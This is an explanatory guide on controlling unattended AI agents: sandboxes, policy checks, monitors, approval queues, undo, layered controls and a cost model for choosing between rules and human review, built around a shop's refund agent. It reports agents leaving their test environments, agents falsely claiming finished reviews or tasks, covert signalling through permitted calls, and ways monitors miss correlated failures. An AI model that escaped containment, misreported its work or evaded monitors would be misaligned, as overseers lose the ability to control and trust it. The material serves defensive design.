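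Products can mix the two behaviours, so an operator needs to check each control separately. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* says that if the service that looks up the rules on which tools an agent may use has a persistent error, the agent receives no tools at all. But it also says that a tool with no rule at any level is allowed, so failing closed protects against a broken lookup service but not against a missing rule. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that GitLab's command-line program approves tool calls automatically in headless mode, which runs without a person at the terminal, and advises using a controlled sandbox there. An operator who follows that advice relies on the sandbox instead of approval, so if the sandbox is absent, the agent runs with neither.

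Enforced limits can also stop work by accident. In June 2026 a change to GitLab's default settings prevented agents' jobs from starting when the sandbox was on. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) explains that the sandbox's network proxy couldn't handle a type of connection the jobs needed. Projects with customised settings kept working. An operator in this position may be tempted to turn the sandbox off, and may then forget to turn it back on.

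The refund agent can fail closed, since its customers can wait until morning. An agent that frees disk space on a busy server needs a fallback that works without the agent's controls, such as a short fixed script that deletes temporary files and wakes an engineer. The script can't solve an unfamiliar problem, but it doesn't need a monitor because it doesn't use a model.

### Testing the boundary

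In 2026, AI laboratories' own agents left their test environments, according to OpenAI's report on one incident and a METR review described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Agents can leave the environments meant to contain them, so operators should test a boundary before relying on it.

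GitLab suggests running a job that prints evidence of what the sandbox enforces. The shop's owner could do something similar in a test copy of her system by having the harness attempt a refund of $101, a refund to the wrong card and a connection to an address outside the allowlist, and confirming that each one fails. She would also check that a correct $64 refund goes through, because a monitor that refused everything would pass the other tests.

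Those tests cover a running monitor. To find out whether it fails closed, she has to switch it off, start the agent and see whether any refund goes through. She should also make the order database unavailable, since the card rule can't work without it. In a commentary for SC Media, Ziv Karliner, the head of Pillar Security, recommends testing what an agent does when something blocks its task or a tool fails, and repeating the relevant tests whenever the model, tools or permissions change substantially. His company has an interest in selling such work, but the gift-card tool shows why a test from last month may no longer apply.

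### Limits that stop good work

A limit that is too strict can change how an agent works as well as what it finishes. GitLab's sandbox at first stopped agents from writing to most of the computer's standard temporary folder. Agents habitually use that folder, so some copied whole projects into the working directory instead, where the copies could get mixed up with the real work. GitLab's developers then let agents write to the temporary folder.

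Blocking an action can sometimes help an agent complete its task, as FORGE's airline rules did, although agents completed slightly fewer tasks under Sapien's policies. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) investigated when blocking helps, using the airline tasks from τ²-bench. The booking tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. If an agent cancels a ticket against policy, the tool reports success and the agent may tell the customer that everything went well. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error.

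Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks in ordinary code. Before a tool changes a booking, each check reads the database and compares the proposed call with one part of the policy. The cancellation check, for instance, covers the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. If it blocks the call, the booking stays unchanged and the agent receives the reason.

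The agent attempted 50 tasks five times each with the checks and five times without. Its success rate was 29.6% without the checks and 42.0% with them, and the 95% interval for the gain was 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 15 new attempts per task, the rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent was also more consistent with the checks, completing 26% of tasks on all five attempts, compared with 8% without them.

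Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked at least one call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The change on the other tasks could easily be chance. In one task, the customer lies about timing to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Two models handled this correctly in all 16 attempts with the checks, and at most once in 16 without them. The check reads the time from the database, so it still works when the customer's story misleads the model.

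#### Which checks helped

Reddy and colleagues then compared every blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution, including calls blocked by a fifth check that they had tried but left out of the main set.

| What the check covered | Calls blocked | Rightly blocked | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a booking | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Changing a record the agent hadn't read | 90 | 70 | 20 |
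| Changing baggage | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy tickets | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| Changing the number of passengers | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage check was wrong 40 times out of 42, even though it applied its rule the same way every time. Only the cancellation check clearly improved task success, which fell when the researchers removed that check and rose when they removed any one of the others. Some of those differences may be chance. The passenger check blocked nine violations without a mistake, whether or not the agent then completed the task, so it is still worth having if the airline wants its policy followed.

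#### When the checks did not help

Extra checks did not help where the tools already enforced the policy. The retail tools in τ²-bench refuse a forbidden cancellation and return an error, which signals that the agent has to try something else. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 62.5% without the extra checks and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that blocked corrected requests the tools would have accepted. On another benchmark, a simpler check found nothing to block in 200 tasks.

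Some agents failed to recover after a refusal. In one airline task, GPT-4o mini kept running into the same check and failed all five attempts. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6% overall but did worse on three tasks in which a check intervened. Its overall gain is less certain, because the 95% interval extends down to 0.4 points and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment.

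The evidence for a benefit comes from one type of work, and Reddy and colleagues tested the checks on the same tasks they wrote them for. Part of the gain may also come from the explanation given with each refusal, which a bare block wouldn't provide. The checks also fail open. If one crashes, the harness records the error and allows the call, so that a bug doesn't block good work. In the shop, an order with no recorded price might crash the price check, and the refund would then go through for whatever amount the agent chose.

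The shop's own checks should help most where its tools accept any request. If the payment service already blocks refunds larger than the customer's payment, a second check on that amount will rarely matter. The service has no record of the owner's nightly cap and can't verify that the agent has identified the right customer, so she needs her own checks for those.

### A refund refused halfway

A refusal prevents one action, but the agent may already have completed others that depended on it. Suppose the shop has paid out $1,950 when the agent reaches the $64 lamp, and it works in this order:

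1. Look up the order.
2. Mark the order as refunded in the shop's records.
3. Send $64 to the customer's card.
4. Email the customer that the money is on its way.

The harness allows the first two steps and refuses the third, the payment, because it would exceed the $2,000 cap. The cap has worked as intended, but if the agent ignores the refusal and sends the email, the customer waits for money that never left the shop's account. The shop's records wrongly show the refund as paid, so he may have trouble convincing anyone that it wasn't. The following night, a rule against refunding an order twice will block the correct payment.

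#### Returning the reason

The harness can explain the refusal and let the agent replan, which works well if the agent can correct the call, for example by using the right card. But if the harness refuses a $64 refund with a message that says only that $50 remains under the cap, the agent might send $50. That payment satisfies every limit, but it leaves the customer $14 short, and the rule against second refunds blocks the rest. A better message would name an acceptable next step, such as marking the refund as pending and moving on to the next complaint. The harness also needs a limit on repeated refusals, like the one Codex applies, in case the agent keeps trying.

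#### Holding the action

The harness can instead keep the $64 refund in a queue. GitLab offers such a pause for individual tools, and its default settings for an early version made tools that write or delete wait for a person. The lamp refund may not need a person, because its only problem is that the night's money has run out. The harness could release it when the next night's allowance begins, provided it still passes every check. While the refund waits, the harness has to hold the email as well, and the record should show the refund as pending.

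#### Stopping the job

Stopping makes most sense when the refusal suggests that the agent has gone wrong. If it proposes a refund to an unknown card, the text that misled it is probably still in its context and may affect how it handles the next complaint. If each complaint has its own session, the harness can end that session and continue with the rest of the queue, but if one session handles the whole night's complaints, stopping it leaves every later customer unanswered.

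A stopped job also leaves its finished steps in place. The lamp order would still be marked "refunded" in the morning, so the harness needs a log of which steps took effect, kept outside the agent's control. Without it, the owner would have to compare the order records with the bank statement to find the missing payment.

#### Undoing the completed part

In the 1987 paper *Sagas*, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way to handle long database jobs that fail partway. A developer writes a compensating step for each step in the job. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the ones it had completed. For the lamp order, the harness would change the status from "refunded" back to "paid".

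A compensating step, which reverses the effect of an earlier action, is itself an action, so the monitor may block it. If a rule prevents the agent from changing an order once it is marked "refunded", the agent cannot correct the record. The harness should therefore make the correction itself, using its log and permission the owner gave in advance. A sent email cannot be reversed, so the only remedy is an apology.

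Changing the order of the steps avoids most of this. Before the agent alters anything, the harness can check the proposed refund against every limit and set aside $64 of the night's allowance. If the allowance is too small, the harness refuses the refund while the records are still correct. Otherwise the agent marks the refund as pending, sends the money, marks the order as refunded and then emails the customer. If a step fails before any money has moved, the harness returns the $64 to the allowance.

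The payment service may take the request and then lose its connection before confirming that the money has moved. If the harness tries again, it may pay the customer twice, and if it cancels the job, it may record a completed refund as unpaid. Many payment services accept a unique reference with each request and ignore repeats with the same reference, so the harness can safely retry. If the shop's service doesn't support this, the harness should leave the refund pending and keep the $64 set aside until someone can check the account.

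## Harm that neither rules nor reviewers prevent

Suppose every control in the shop works as designed for a whole night. The harness applies the limits, the records are accurate, and refunds above $50 wait for the owner's approval. That night, 40 customers write that a $49 item arrived broken. The agent looks up each order, refunds the card that paid for it and sends an apology. All 40 claims are false. One group of people opened the 40 accounts and now has both the goods and $1,960.

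Each refund is below the $100 ceiling and goes to the correct card, and the total is $40 under the nightly cap. None is large enough to need the owner's approval, but she would probably have given it, because the complaints are ordinary and the order records confirm that each customer bought and received the item. The fraud shows only when someone compares the claims with one another or with the goods.

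| Added check | Effect on the 40 claims |
|---|---|
| Lower the ceiling to $40 | Blocks them, along with every honest refund above $40, and doesn't show which are false |
| Allow one refund per customer | Passes them, because each account claims once |
| Have a second person or a model review each claim | Probably passes them, because the reviewer reads the same complaint and order record |
| Hold refunds after five complaints about one product | Exposes them only if they concern a few products |
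| Count refunds by delivery address | Exposes them if the orders went to a few addresses |
| Compare the number of refunds between $45 and $50 with a usual night | Exposes the cluster, but not which claims are false |
| Pay only after the item comes back | Exposes each false claim, because the item is intact or never arrives |

Counting refunds by address is easy, but honest customers in one office building also share an address, so the harness should hold refunds to a shared address rather than refuse them. Requiring returns is the strongest check, though postage may cost more than a cheap item is worth. The owner could instead ask for returns from five of the 40 claimants, chosen at random. If only ten of the claims were false, the sample would have a 78% chance of including at least one of them. That could alert her to the fraud, but it wouldn't identify the false claims outside the sample.

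### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

An agent can also produce a forbidden result through its own permitted steps. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes the basic case, an agent that may read a confidential document and may also send outside messages. Neither permission forbids doing one after the other. A rule that checks the agent's earlier calls can block this, but only if someone anticipated the combination.

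Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers judged the request to send `report.csv` to an auditor, call this a cumulative violation, which appears only when someone relates the proposed call to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is evident in the call itself. A rule that checks recipients and a person reviewing the request both let `report.csv` through because the request alone doesn't show the raw invoice rows.

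The Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval design, follows four principles. It repeats the user's restriction word for word, shows the exact action that will run, states the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and links each statement to the recorded events behind it. The software records which files each new file came from. If the agent reads three files and then writes a fourth, the software assumes that all three may have contributed. Before a consequential action, the software returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown, where "unknown" means the record is incomplete.

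Hossain and colleagues also used these verdicts in an automatic gate, with no human reviewer, that blocked anything judged a violation or unknown. They tested the gate with two small open-weight models on 24 pairs of tasks, each pair made up of an attacked version and a harmless one. The agents caused unauthorised effects in 110 of 240 attacked runs without the gate and in 13 of 240 with it. The number of harmless runs completed fell from 214 to 206 of 240 with the gate.

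In a separate test, the software flagged 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It flagged 16 of the cumulative violations when the researchers removed its memory of earlier steps, and 51 when some records of the tools' activity were missing. Enforced limits can therefore stop most of these workflows if the software has a complete record of what the tools do. The researchers built the tasks themselves, so the results may not apply to a real office.

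A human reviewer offers little protection against the cases the software misses. The statement on the approval screen comes from the same record the software uses, so if a link between two files is missing from that record, the reviewer doesn't see it either. Even with accurate statements, the volunteers approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations. The operator could remove the risk by giving only the summary totals to the agent that writes to the auditor.

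### Leaks through a permitted channel

Some leaks consist entirely of messages that are each harmless on their own. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies research agents that read a company's private documents and also search the web. In one example, an agent looks for a retailer's traffic growth in 2020, finds in a private document that it was 15%, and then uses that figure in a search on another subject. Someone who sees all the searches, such as the search provider, can work out that the retailer's traffic grew by 15%.

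An agent's web searches can together reveal private facts, even if a rule permits each query and a person approving them one at a time would have no reason to object. Gurung and colleagues tested this by having a second model read all of an agent's queries and try to infer private facts. When the research agent was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, the second model succeeded at least partly in 34.0% of tasks. A privacy warning in the agent's instructions reduced this rate to 25.5%. Training the agent only to answer more accurately raised it to 51.8%, partly because the agent searched more.

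Training that also penalised leaks reduced the rate to 6.5%, and the agent still completed more tasks than before any training (58.1% compared with 48.7%). When software also removed every name from the queries, leaks fell to 1.1% and completed tasks to 52.6%. The measured leak rate depends on which model checks for leaks. In a set of 100 tasks after the privacy training, the original judge found leaks in 7.3%, while Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model, found them in 14.3%. The test also assumed an observer who sees every query in order, which makes it harsher than many real settings.

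An operator who can't accept the remaining leaks has to keep the private documents separate from the web. Tiffany and colleagues note that even then, a compromised agent could signal through the timing or order of permitted calls.

### Mistaken or vague instructions

Suppose the shop's owner decides to refund everyone who bought the smoking lamp, model L-12, but types L-20. The agent refunds 30 buyers of a working $45 lamp, a total of $1,350. The rules allow each refund because the amount and card are correct. An employee who checked the refunds against the owner's instruction would find that they matched.

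Zanolini (2026) describes the general problem in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, a study of payment approval. Monitors that check whether a payment matches the request and the evidence will approve a correctly formed payment that should not be made. Tiffany and colleagues suggest a separate step in which the user confirms unusual or high-risk actions, even when they fall within the request. They add that software can't tell from the request alone how much risk the user accepts.

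For an overnight job, the question has to come before the owner goes to bed. The harness could work out which orders her instruction covers and show her a preview, such as "30 refunds for L-20, a product with no complaints". Seeing that there are no complaints might help her notice the typing error, which she could miss if she only reread her instruction. A preview helps less with a vague instruction. If she tells the agent to "be fair" to customers with late parcels, a list of likely refunds can show her how the agent interprets the phrase tonight, but tomorrow's complaints may raise questions she hasn't considered.

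### More output than anyone can read

The owner might also have the agent rewrite 3,000 product descriptions overnight. Software can check their length and reject banned words, but it can't verify whether a lamp is really safe to use outdoors. Reading them all at a minute each would take the owner 50 hours.

Software companies already face this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company that set out in June 2025 to double the code changes each engineer completed. Ten months later it had come close to that target, and by then AI had written about 90% of the changes. Changes per reviewer doubled, automated reviewers came to cover more changes than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The study found no sign of worse code, since the rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat,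 but those rates include only faults that someone noticed.

Public projects show a similar pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in a large GitHub dataset received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. For the accounts that submitted the most changes, the share reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The gap in review rates between AI-written and other changes disappeared when each contributor counted equally, so the volume of submissions may matter more than who or what wrote the code.

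A model can read all 3,000 descriptions, but it would also need the manufacturers' data sheets to compare them with. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that a model reviewing code without a separate specification can only check the code against itself.

Sampling lets the owner estimate the error rate but doesn't make the output safe. If 30 of the 3,000 descriptions were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 36% of the time. If she found one, the other 29 would still be on the website. She could have the agent rewrite only as many descriptions as she can read, or keep it from changing statements about safety.

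### Work the agent silently leaves undone

If an agent answers only 34 of the night's 40 complaints but reports that it has finished, a monitor has no action to block, and the owner reads that the work was completed.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens. They asked agents running on twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files such as a payments service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files in a task fitted in the model's context window. The researchers counted a file as read if at least one line unique to it reached the agent.

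Even by that lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The final report was misleading in 80.4% of these incomplete runs, falsely claiming a complete review in 52.8% and not mentioning the gap in 27.5%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A model classified the reports, so the exact split could change with another judge, but the researchers determined which files the agents had opened from the record of tool calls alone.

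An agent's work can pass tests even when the agent wrongly reports that it is complete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to create the same database indexes for new, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes for some tables.

The shop's harness can compare the complaints received with the replies sent and list the six that have no answer, without relying on the agent's account. But a reply that says only "We are looking into it" would count as an answer. Agents can also skip a step within a task. *PolicyGuide* (2026) points out that a check that runs only when an agent proposes a change misses earlier failures, such as not gathering the evidence. A rule could require the agent to open a customer's photograph before it pays, but could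 not require it to consider what the photograph shows.

### Harm that is complete before anyone can respond

Suppose a customer asks about the smoking lamp and the agent tells him it is safe to keep using. The rules allow the email because it goes to the correct recipient and moves no money. The owner would object, but she doesn't read it until four hours later, when the customer may already have switched the lamp back on.

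Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for undoing an action exactly:

- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever wants to restore it can do so without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The email fails the third condition as soon as the customer reads it, even if the shop deletes its own copy. Their catalogue of 536 agent tools puts 203 above the read-only class, including 115 in the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts, and when one of the authors reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the catalogue. Most of the others put the tool in a less reversible class.

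Restoring a file can do further damage if someone has worked on it since. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased a later writer's changes. Merging kept both the restored text and the later changes when they were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. What an undo needs must also be saved before the action. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools that do this, for example by saving a database's contents before deleting it, but it treats outside email and payments as actions that no such preparation can make reversible.

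### Removing the capability or narrowing the task

The surest protection is to take the dangerous tool away. If the shop's agent can prepare refunds but can't pay them, the 40 false claims cost nothing overnight. The owner still has to decide on them in the morning, and if she considers them one by one, she may pay all 40.

Narrowing the task keeps some of the benefit. The agent could pay only for parcels that the courier's records list as lost, and leave every claim about broken goods for the owner to handle in the morning. It would then rely on a record the customer doesn't control instead of the customer's word. But the owner would still have to decide the cases that take the most judgement, and the agent can still overlook a lost parcel.

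### Delaying the effect

A delayed action goes ahead unless someone cancels it in time, whereas an action in an approval queue waits until someone approves it. *Cordon* (2026) holds an agent's outside effects until the whole job passes its checks, because once they occur the operator can only investigate or compensate. In *Atomix* (2026), researchers made jobs that sent real emails and web messages fail in five ways. In 500 trials, their system released none of the messages it should have held. Two older methods matched that result but needed more code for each tool.

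Those results show that software can hold a message reliably once something has marked the job as bad, but the shop still needs a reason to cancel. If refunds wait 12 hours, the owner has time to stop the 40 payments after breakfast, but she may not notice the pattern if they are listed in order of arrival. Grouping the pending refunds by amount and address would help her see it. The delay also has to last until she can check the refunds, and a four-hour hold on a 3 a.m. refund ends just as she wakes up.

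Requiring approval for every action that might be irreversible would slow the work considerably. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classification to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that it would have required approval 1,904 times, about 1.6 per run.

### Checking outcomes against an independent record

Accountants traditionally pay an invoice only if it agrees with the purchase order and the record of goods received, a check called a three-way match. The person who asks for the money doesn't control all three documents. The shop could do the same with the order, the complaint and a warehouse scan of the returned item.

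The shop's order table is a poor check on the agent if the agent can edit it. A bank statement is better because it shows what the shop paid. It would reveal a refund that the agent reported but never sent, though payments on the 40 false claims would look correct. A record can be used to check only what it contains evidence about, and for some questions, such as whether an apology was tactful, no record exists. A check that runs after payment limits later losses but does not recover the first one.

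### Requiring two authorisations

A second approval helps if the second approver has different evidence. In April 2024, a Citigroup employee missed an error that credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before it was processed the next morning. Fortune (2025) reported that a third employee caught the error 90 minutes after it posted by noticing a problem with the bank's account balances, not by rechecking the transaction. The bank reversed it several hours later. One case can't show how often second approvals fail.

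Zanolini tested this idea with twelve small models that approved or refused payments. They came from four model families, and within each family the models read different sources, such as the invoice or the company's own record of the supplier. False evidence led models to approve a fraudulent payment only if they read the false source. A rule that required approval from at least two models that read different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that only counted votes was equally safe but blocked 7.4%.

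The two-source rule didn't stop every attack. One misleading note led so many models to refuse a correct payment that only models reading a single source still approved it. Adding an ordinary rule engine, which misleading text doesn't affect, fixed this for the attacks in the study.

At the shop, an employee who reads the same complaint as the owner adds little compared with confirmation from the warehouse that a broken item has arrived, provided the warehouse doesn't just copy the customer's description. If the owner's message named the wrong lamp to refund and was the only evidence of what she wanted, neither check would correct the mistake.

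### Not running the job unattended

If none of these measures reduces the possible harm enough, the operator can run the agent only while someone is available. This helps most with harm that a person can recognise and stop in time, such as a bad reply that waits a minute for the owner's approval. It helps less with the false claims, which look ordinary even when someone is there to check them, and people who approve many actions in a row become less attentive. Urgent work, such as freeing disk space on a server, would still need a fallback at night.

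### Whether combining controls is enough

Supporters of layered controls can reply that no sensible operator relies on just one. If a rule and a reviewer each miss 10% of dangerous actions, together they will miss 1% only if the reviewer also catches 90% of the actions that the rule missed.

Suppose instead that 5% of dangerous actions look harmless to every control, as the false claims do, and that each control independently misses 10% of the rest. Each control then misses 14.5% overall. If all their misses were independent, three such controls would together miss only 0.3%, but they miss 5.1%. Adding more controls of the same kind cannot bring the figure below 5%.

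Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far the miss rate of combined controls differs from the product of their separate miss rates. The test used 560 actions that a control should block, a set of 174 fixed rules and four model reviewers. The table shows two of the combinations.

| Combination | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
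|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Combining rules with a model worked almost as well as multiplying their miss rates predicts, which is good evidence for using both. Adding a second model to the first helped much less. Yang also calculated how many independent controls would give the same result as each combination. When any action sent to a person counted as missed, two models were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent controls, and the rules with one model were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

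Yang had too little data to establish that rules and models are independent, and doesn't claim that they are. On the 87 actions from areas the rules weren't written for, such as cloud accounts, the rules missed 52.9%, so they left about half of the model's misses uncaught. The test included no attacker who adapted to the controls. Reviewers also saw only the text of single actions, so the test couldn't include a danger that appears only across 40 refunds or in a record nobody consulted.

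Some combinations also assume that a person is available when no one is. One of Yang's models sent 47 of the 560 actions to a person instead of deciding. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those 47 counted as caught and 9.8% if they counted as missed. Overnight, the higher rate applies unless the harness holds the action until someone answers.

A person who reviews commands alongside a model may miss the same dangerous ones. Anthropic's paid testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that its model reviewer missed.

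A control's accuracy when used alone is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to other controls. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the rules' overall miss rate fell by a fifth, but they caught no more of the cases that a group of three models had missed. In the shop, the warehouse scan covers only returned goods, so it would do badly as the only control on refunds. But it could expose the 40 false claims because it doesn't rely on the complaints and order records that the limits, the owner and a model reviewer all use.

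## Choosing a form of control for a given workflow

For each job, an operator has to weigh what a control would prevent against what it would cost. A warehouse scan, for example, may be worth its cost to a shop that handles hundreds of returns a month but not to one that handles two.

### How often and how much

Review lowers the chance that a bad action goes ahead, while a cap limits how much bad actions can cost in total. Suppose the refund agent misreads the shop's policy and proposes 200 wrong refunds of $60 in one night, or $12,000. A reviewer who catches 60% of them still lets $4,800 through. With the nightly cap, the shop can't lose more than $2,000 in refunds, even if nobody catches any of the wrong ones.

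On an ordinary night with a single wrong refund of $95, the cap does nothing, but a reviewer has a fair chance of preventing the loss. An operator who doesn't know how often the agent goes wrong should still set the cap first, because its effect doesn't depend on how many errors a reviewer catches.

A cap limits only what it counts, so this one doesn't limit the harm from a leaked address. Other measures can limit some other kinds of harm. For instance, a tested backup limits the damage from a wrong deletion to roughly what the business loses while someone restores the data.

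### The break-even test

With the bounds in place, the operator can compare rules with a person for each type of action. The comparison needs ten quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that a proposed action is dangerous |
| *L* | Loss if a dangerous action goes ahead |
| *r* and *h* | Shares of dangerous actions that the rules and the person catch |
| *c* and *d* | Cost of one review, and cost of the delay while the action waits |
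| *f* and *b* | Share of safe actions that the rules wrongly block, and cost of each such block |
| *S* and *N* | Monthly upkeep of the rules, and number of actions a month |

With rules, the average cost per action is `pL(1 − r) + (1 − p)fb + S/N`. With a person, it is `pL(1 − h) + c + d`. Subtracting one from the other shows that rules are the cheaper control when:

```
pL(r − h) + c + d  >  (1 − p)fb + S/N
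```

The left side is what the operator gains by using rules: the difference in losses plus the reviews and waiting avoided. The right side is the cost of the rules' wrongful blocks and upkeep. A cap or a backup reduces *L*.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a simpler model that compares review with no review. It assumes that a reviewed action does no harm, so the operator should review everything if the expected harm per action exceeds the cost of a review, and otherwise nothing. This rule changes if errors spread, because later actions then build on unchecked mistakes. In the paper's example, the harm per action is a third of the review cost, yet the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The paper describes the model as conceptual and doesn't estimate it from data.

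The break-even formula also ignores such spreading, and it leaves out several other things:

- People wrongly refuse safe actions too. In Yan's study, participants who approved every action let through 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they refused about 6%. Counting this would move the result towards rules.
- A person's catch rate isn't fixed. It tends to fall as she reviews more actions, as in Turan's simulation.
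- A person may notice something that isn't in the proposed action, such as a pattern of smoking lamps.
- The cheapest choice may be neither control. Rules are worth having on their own only if `pLr` exceeds their costs, and a person only if `pLh` exceeds `c + d`.

The operator should run the test separately for each type of action, because one job can include several types. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) likewise calculates the cost of oversight from how often a case reaches each step that needs a person. If an automatic decision costs one cent and a human one costs 50 cents, the shop's 160 calls in a night cost $80 when the owner reviews them all and about $5.50 when she reviews only the eight refunds above $50.

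### Three workloads

The numbers in these cases are illustrative. All three cases leave out the cost of delay (*d* = 0). In the first two, the rules wrongly block 2% of safe actions, each wrong block costs $5, and maintaining the rules costs $2,000 a month. The person's catch rates come from the experiments described earlier, which found 14% for people who answer many prompts and 60% for people who answer few.

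**Server clean-up.** An agent deletes old files 1,000 times a month. One deletion in 1,000 is dangerous and would cost $50,000, so the expected loss without any control is $50 per deletion. Rules about file paths catch 80% of the dangerous deletions and cost $2.10 per deletion. A person clicking through prompts catches 14% and costs 50 cents per prompt (about 30 seconds of work at $60 an hour). The rules prevent $33 more in expected losses per deletion and cost $1.60 more, so they are better by about $31 per deletion.

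The operator could add a person to review the actions the rules allow. If she still caught 14% of the remaining dangerous deletions, each review would prevent $1.40 of expected loss and cost 50 cents. If her catch rate fell to 5%, as it did among Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts, each review would prevent only 50 cents of expected loss, the same as its cost.

An agent writes ten emails a month about contracts. One in 100 contains a serious mistake, such as a promise the company can't keep, which would cost $50,000. Rules can check the recipient and the attachment but not the promise, so they catch 20% of the mistakes. A person who spends ten minutes on each email, at a cost of $10, catches 60%. Expected losses are therefore $400 per email with rules and $200 with a person. The rules also cost $2,000 a month to maintain, or $200 per email. Including expected losses, human review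 costs about $390 less per email than rules, and would still cost $190 less if the rules needed no maintenance.

**A migration with no tested backup.** An agent moves a company's database to a new system. The chance of a disastrous mistake is one in 1,000, and the loss would be $10 million. Rules catch 80% of such mistakes and a person catches 60%. If their errors are independent, both together leave this expected loss:

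```
0.001 × $10,000,000 × (1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) = $800
```

If the migration is worth less than $800 to the company, even both controls together are not enough. The two controls' errors also may not be independent. If the person missed everything the rules missed, the expected loss would be $2,000. The expected loss is also a poor guide when the company couldn't survive losing $10 million. A tested backup would help more than a third control. If it reduced the worst loss to $100,000, the expected loss with both controls would fall to $8.

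### When the inputs are wrong

An operator rarely knows *p* to within a factor of ten, and catch rates vary widely between studies. The next table shows the first two cases with one input changed at a time.

| Change | Server clean-up | Contract emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rules by $31 | Person by $390 |
| Danger ten times rarer | Rules by $1.70 | Person by $210 |
| Danger ten times more common | Rules by $328 | Person by $2,190 |
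| Person's catch rate swapped (60% for clean-up, 14% for emails) | Rules by $8 | Person by $160 |
| Rules catch only 13% | Person by $2 | Person by $425 |
| Upkeep of $3,940 a month | Rules by $29 | Person by $584 |

The 13% comes from Yan's participants, whose own rules automatically blocked 31 of 245 overreach actions. Using this rate is the only change in the table that reverses a result. The clean-up rules are the better choice only if they catch more than about 17% of dangerous deletions, so the operator should test them on known dangerous commands before relying on them.

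The US Securities and Exchange Commission estimated in 2010 that a broker would spend $47,300 a year maintaining automatic limits on its trades. Limits on a small agent may cost much less to maintain, but the cost is still real. Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

If dangerous deletions were 100 times rarer than assumed, both controls would cost more than they saved. The rules would cost $2.10 to prevent 40 cents of expected loss, and human supervision would cost 50 cents to prevent 7 cents. The operator could then let the agent work within its bounds and check the results occasionally.

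Changing two inputs together can matter more. Suppose the company sends 1,000 contract emails a month instead of ten. The upkeep of the rules falls to $2 an email, and the reviewer, with 167 hours of reading a month, may catch only 14% of the mistakes. Rules then cost about $38 less per email than review, but they still let through 80% of the mistakes, for an expected loss of $400 per email. The formula compares the costs of the two controls, but the cheaper one may still be inadequate. This company should prevent the agent from making promises, for example by having it fill in approved templates.

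The same calculation works for a model reviewer, using the model's catch rate and wrongful blocks instead of the rules'. In the clean-up case, a model that misses 17% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's did on real overreach, costs nearly $4 less per action than the rules, ignoring its running cost. A model that performs as Ji and colleagues found on ambiguous server work costs about $29 more. The operator therefore needs to test the reviewer on cases like those in the job.

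When someone can eventually establish which actions were wrong, Turan recommends measuring both candidate controls against those findings and using the better one. For claims of broken goods, the random returns suggested earlier would provide those findings.

### A table for choosing

An operator without estimates can start from the job's response time, reversibility and volume. Response time comes first because nobody can review an action that can't wait. Reversibility affects how large a loss can become, and volume affects both the upkeep per action and the reviewer's attention.

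| Job | Volume | Can someone undo it? | Can a rule state the danger? | Time available | Preferred control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting temporary files | High | Mostly | Yes | Seconds | Rules, within a bound on which folders the agent can reach |
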